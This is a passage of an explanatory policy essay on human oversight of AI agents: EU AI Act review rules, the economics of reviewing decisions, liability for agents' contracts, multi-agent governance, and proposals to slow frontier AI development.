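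The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses more on the reviewer. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The Act requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

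Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so suppliers have a reason to release them before those dates.

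The high-risk list includes credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and recruitment, including targeted job advertisements. An advertising agent might therefore fall under Article 14 when it advertises a job at a bakery, but not when it advertises the bakery's bread. Share trading, ordinary price setting and shopping agents are not on the list, so the Act would have changed few delegation steps in those markets.

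### Ten thousand approvals a day

Suppose a law required a person to approve every decision, and an insurer's agent made 10,000 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, so the insurer would need twelve people reviewing for seven hours a day. A single reviewer working the same hours could still formally comply by spending two and a half seconds on each decision.

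Suppose also that 100 of the decisions are wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a wrong decision notices the mistake 80 per cent of the time. One who rushes notices 13.6 per cent, the rate at which testers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The insurer could organise the work in several ways:

| Method | Reviewers | Decisions reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Mistakes caught |
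|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything properly | 12 | 10,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Rush through everything | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 14 |
| Read a random sample | 1 | 840 | 8 | 7 |
| Read the 840 that software rates riskiest | 1 | 840 | 60, if the ratings are fairly good | 48 |

A law requiring approval of every decision would allow the second method and forbid the fourth, although the fourth catches more than three times as many mistakes. The random sample catches the fewest mistakes, but it shows how many occur among the decisions the software rates as safe. An insurer with two reviewers could assign one to the riskiest decisions and the other to the random sample.

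Whether people can review every decision depends on the value and urgency of the decisions as well as their volume. If reviewers cost £20 an hour, 83 hours of review cost about £1,670, or 17p for each of 10,000 decisions. For insurance claims of £300 each, that is less than 0.06 per cent of their total value. For advertising bids of a penny each, it is almost seventeen times their total value. A claim can also wait until tomorrow, while an auction for a search advertisement ends before anyone could read the bid. Requiring human approval is therefore reasonable for claims, loans and dismissals, if the rule also sets a minimum standard of review.

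Regulators can also run short of reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an American proposal under which the government body CAISI would evaluate advanced AI models before their release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. The shop owner's Monday veto had the same weakness, because orders went out if she was too busy to look. If models instead had to wait for approval, a staff shortage would delay releases rather than weaken the check.

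### Who answers for what an agent agrees to

Contract law has mostly made it easier to remove people from decisions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. Without a rule like this, a supplier might refuse to ship goods until a person at the buyer's firm confirmed the order.

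The same Act lets a person undo some mistakes. If she types 10 instead of 1 while ordering from a shop's software, and the software gives her no chance to correct it, she can usually cancel the order by acting promptly. This rule covers her own slip when dealing with someone else's agent, but does not clearly cover a mistake by her own agent.

A Singapore case shows how strictly a court can hold people to the trades their programs make. In April 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off its market data. The trading firm B2C2 had written a fallback price into its program in case data went missing, and the program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled that Quoine had no right to do so, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. American exchanges, by contrast, could cancel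 the worst trades of the Flash Crash because their rules allowed it. The Singapore court judged whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake mainly by what its programmer knew when writing the program.

A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting offers countries a more forgiving rule. A firm could not rely on an action by another party's system if that party could not reasonably have expected the action and the firm knew or should have known this. The rule would probably protect a traveller whose agent ordered 6,000 cabin suitcases for her, because the shop should have known that she didn't expect such an order. It wouldn't help her if the agent paid £140 for a suitcase that cost £110 elsewhere.

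Courts and consumer regulators have also refused to let businesses blame their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Later that year, the FTC, the American consumer regulator, announced five cases involving AI, and its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

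These rules give a business a reason to check its agent, but don't require anyone to do so before the agent acts. Liability also works poorly when losses are small and spread across many people. A customer who loses £5 because of an agent's mistake is unlikely to sue, so the business may find it cheaper to pay the few who complain than to check the agent.

An older EU consumer right gives shoppers more effective control, because people who buy goods online can usually send them back within 14 days without giving a reason. The buyer of the £140 suitcase doesn't have to prove that her agent chose badly or work out who caused the mistake. She may have to pay the return postage, and the right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates.

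### Rules for the whole marketplace

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must tell advertisers on request, daily and free of charge, what they paid for each advertisement. They must also provide the data advertisers need to verify their advertising independently. This could help advertisers check the results that a platform's agent reports about its own work. These requirements do not give advertisers a right to keep manual settings, so they would not have stopped Meta from removing placement exclusions.

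Agents that deal with other companies' agents raise a further difficulty, because no single firm controls the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework commissioned by Australia's industry department, sorts these systems by the rules all their agents share. The examples here come from markets described earlier.

| Rules in common | Example | Who can act if something goes wrong |
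|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's claims agents | The insurer |
| Several organisations accept shared rules | Trading programs on an exchange | Each firm for its own programs, and the exchange for all of them |
| No central authority | A shopper's agent dealing with an unknown shop on the open web | Each side for itself, or many organisations together |

A firm moves down this table by changing where it uses its agent, even if the agent stays the same. The framework would therefore apply at the delegation step where a firm first lets an agent deal with outsiders, and the firm would have to ask which failures it could no longer stop alone. In the Flash Crash, for instance, a trading firm could switch off its own program, but only the exchange could pause trading for everyone.

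Reid and colleagues also explain why rules that work for employees may fail for agents. A firm can't discipline an agent by threatening to dismiss it, and an agent's identity may last only as long as one task. If thousands of agents run from the same specification, one flaw can cause the same mistake in all of them at once. Reid and colleagues recommend that an identifiable person or organisation answer for each agent. They also want firms to rely more on limits that software enforces, since agents can act faster than people can intervene.

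The framework has no legal force and leaves firms to choose their own safeguards. Encouragingly, in mid-2026 the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom connected agents from different parts of their business, and they limited agents that dealt with outsiders to narrow tasks. Exchanges added many of their safeguards only after crashes, but there may still be time to agree on rules for these agents before many firms depend on them.

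### When one AI company slows down

Until a penalty applied to both insurers, each did better by dropping human review. The companies that develop the most advanced AI say they are in a similar position. They increasingly use AI to do the research that produces the next model, and each fears falling behind if it stops to check.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of these companies, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means for a slowdown, but does not ask for an immediate one. The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

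*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes three steps, only the first of which a company can take alone. For that step, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, access much like an employee's. The second step, common limits on the speed of progress, would need agreement between companies, and Amodei noted that some forms of agreement are "legally challenging" without government support. One likely obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third step would need agreement between countries.

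The evaluators matter because AI companies, like the insurers, can't easily see whether their rivals are being careful. An evaluator inside each company could confirm that the company was keeping a promise without revealing its research to competitors. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

The leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The companies then signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. But eleven weeks after the essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

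*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new advanced model to help develop the next one, giving people time to examine the new model before it takes over more of the research. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

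Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference from the proposed law to the need to balance safety against investor pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

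The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. During a wait of *W* days, the company does work that would have taken *W* / *s* days with the new model, so the wait costs it

*W* × (1 − 1 / *s*)

days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs 7 days and a 90-day wait costs 45. If it adds only a quarter, they cost about 3 days and 18 days. The limit therefore slows a company most when a new model would speed up its research most, which is also when people most need time to check it.

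Anthropic went further when it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety measures. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So one company can slow down somewhat without a law, but a company that is losing the race has less room to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

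A common rule also has limits. A law that binds only American companies would leave foreign ones free to continue. A required wait before release protects nobody if the company doesn't use the time to test the model, or if it must release the model when the wait ends, whatever the tests find.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei's plan of this. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that the proposed requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies with many small, specialised models could not. For example, spending $10 million a year on audits and evaluators would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20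 million.

One reply is to exempt small developers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework whose main duties would apply only to developers of models that could pose catastrophic risks. The Decoder reports that these developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The exemption would largely answer the point about fixed costs, but only while the threshold stays high. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power in future, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Lowering the threshold would reduce the risk from such models but bring back the burden on small firms.

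Amodei's position on liability also fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask for protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that obeying the new law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. But audits and waiting periods could still help a leading company, whatever its motives, by making it harder for others to catch up.

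*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, as Anthropic's delay shows. But that doesn't answer the question in the employees' letter, which was how a company could slow down without giving up its place to a rival.

Some critics want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Their objection is easier to meet than Sacks's, because legislators could adopt the waiting period and let an independent agency decide how long it lasts, who does the evaluations and which models it covers.

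### Ways to take a task back

People can stop using an agent more easily if they keep manual settings, their data, and staff who still know the job.

Manual settings let people keep making a choice themselves after most others have delegated it. But the choice can come to exist in name only, as happened with manual bidding once rivals' autobidders had better information. A law could instead require platforms to keep a few firm limits, such as a list of places where an advertisement must never appear. Such a list would have preserved the choice that some of Meta's advertisers most needed. The platform would have to pay to maintain the list, and its software would have fewer places to test advertisements.

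**Portable data** lets a person change agents without starting again. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a copy of the personal data they have provided, in a form other companies' software can read. The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to offer users continuous access to data from their activity. A European shopper can therefore take her order history from Amazon to another company's agent. But Amazon doesn't have to let that agent shop in its store, and the rules may not cover everything her old agent has inferred about her tastes. Stocker and Lehr warn that such personalisation can lock customers in, and that people become more dependent on an agent the better it serves them. Sharing her history with more companies also increases the risk of misuse.

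Businesses have a similar right under the EU's Data Act, which since September 2025 has required cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor. If her software runs in the cloud, the shop owner could use this right to take her sales records to a new ordering service, but it would not restore her credit with the old wholesaler.

**Staff and skills** are harder to protect by law, but some firms have returned work to people after automating it. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer them. In August, before it had to rebuild the team, the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and offered to let the staff keep them.

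In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but the assistant still handled most enquiries.

Bloomberg reported in 2014 that Toyota had given some work back to people, setting up about 100 workstations in Japan where they made parts by hand so that they would understand the process well enough to improve the machines. At one plant, this helped to cut waste in making crankshafts by 10 per cent.

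These three companies could return work to people without falling further behind a competitor's software every second, as a trading firm would. They also still had, or could easily hire, people who knew the job. An insurer could preserve that option by keeping a small team that decides some claims without the agent's help. Suppose the team costs £200,000 a year and would reduce the cost of restoring human review from £5 million to £1 million. The team pays for itself if the chance of having to restore human review is above 5 per cent a year. A rival without such a team saves £200,000 every year until something goes wrong, so the insurer might drop its own unless a regulator required both to keep one.
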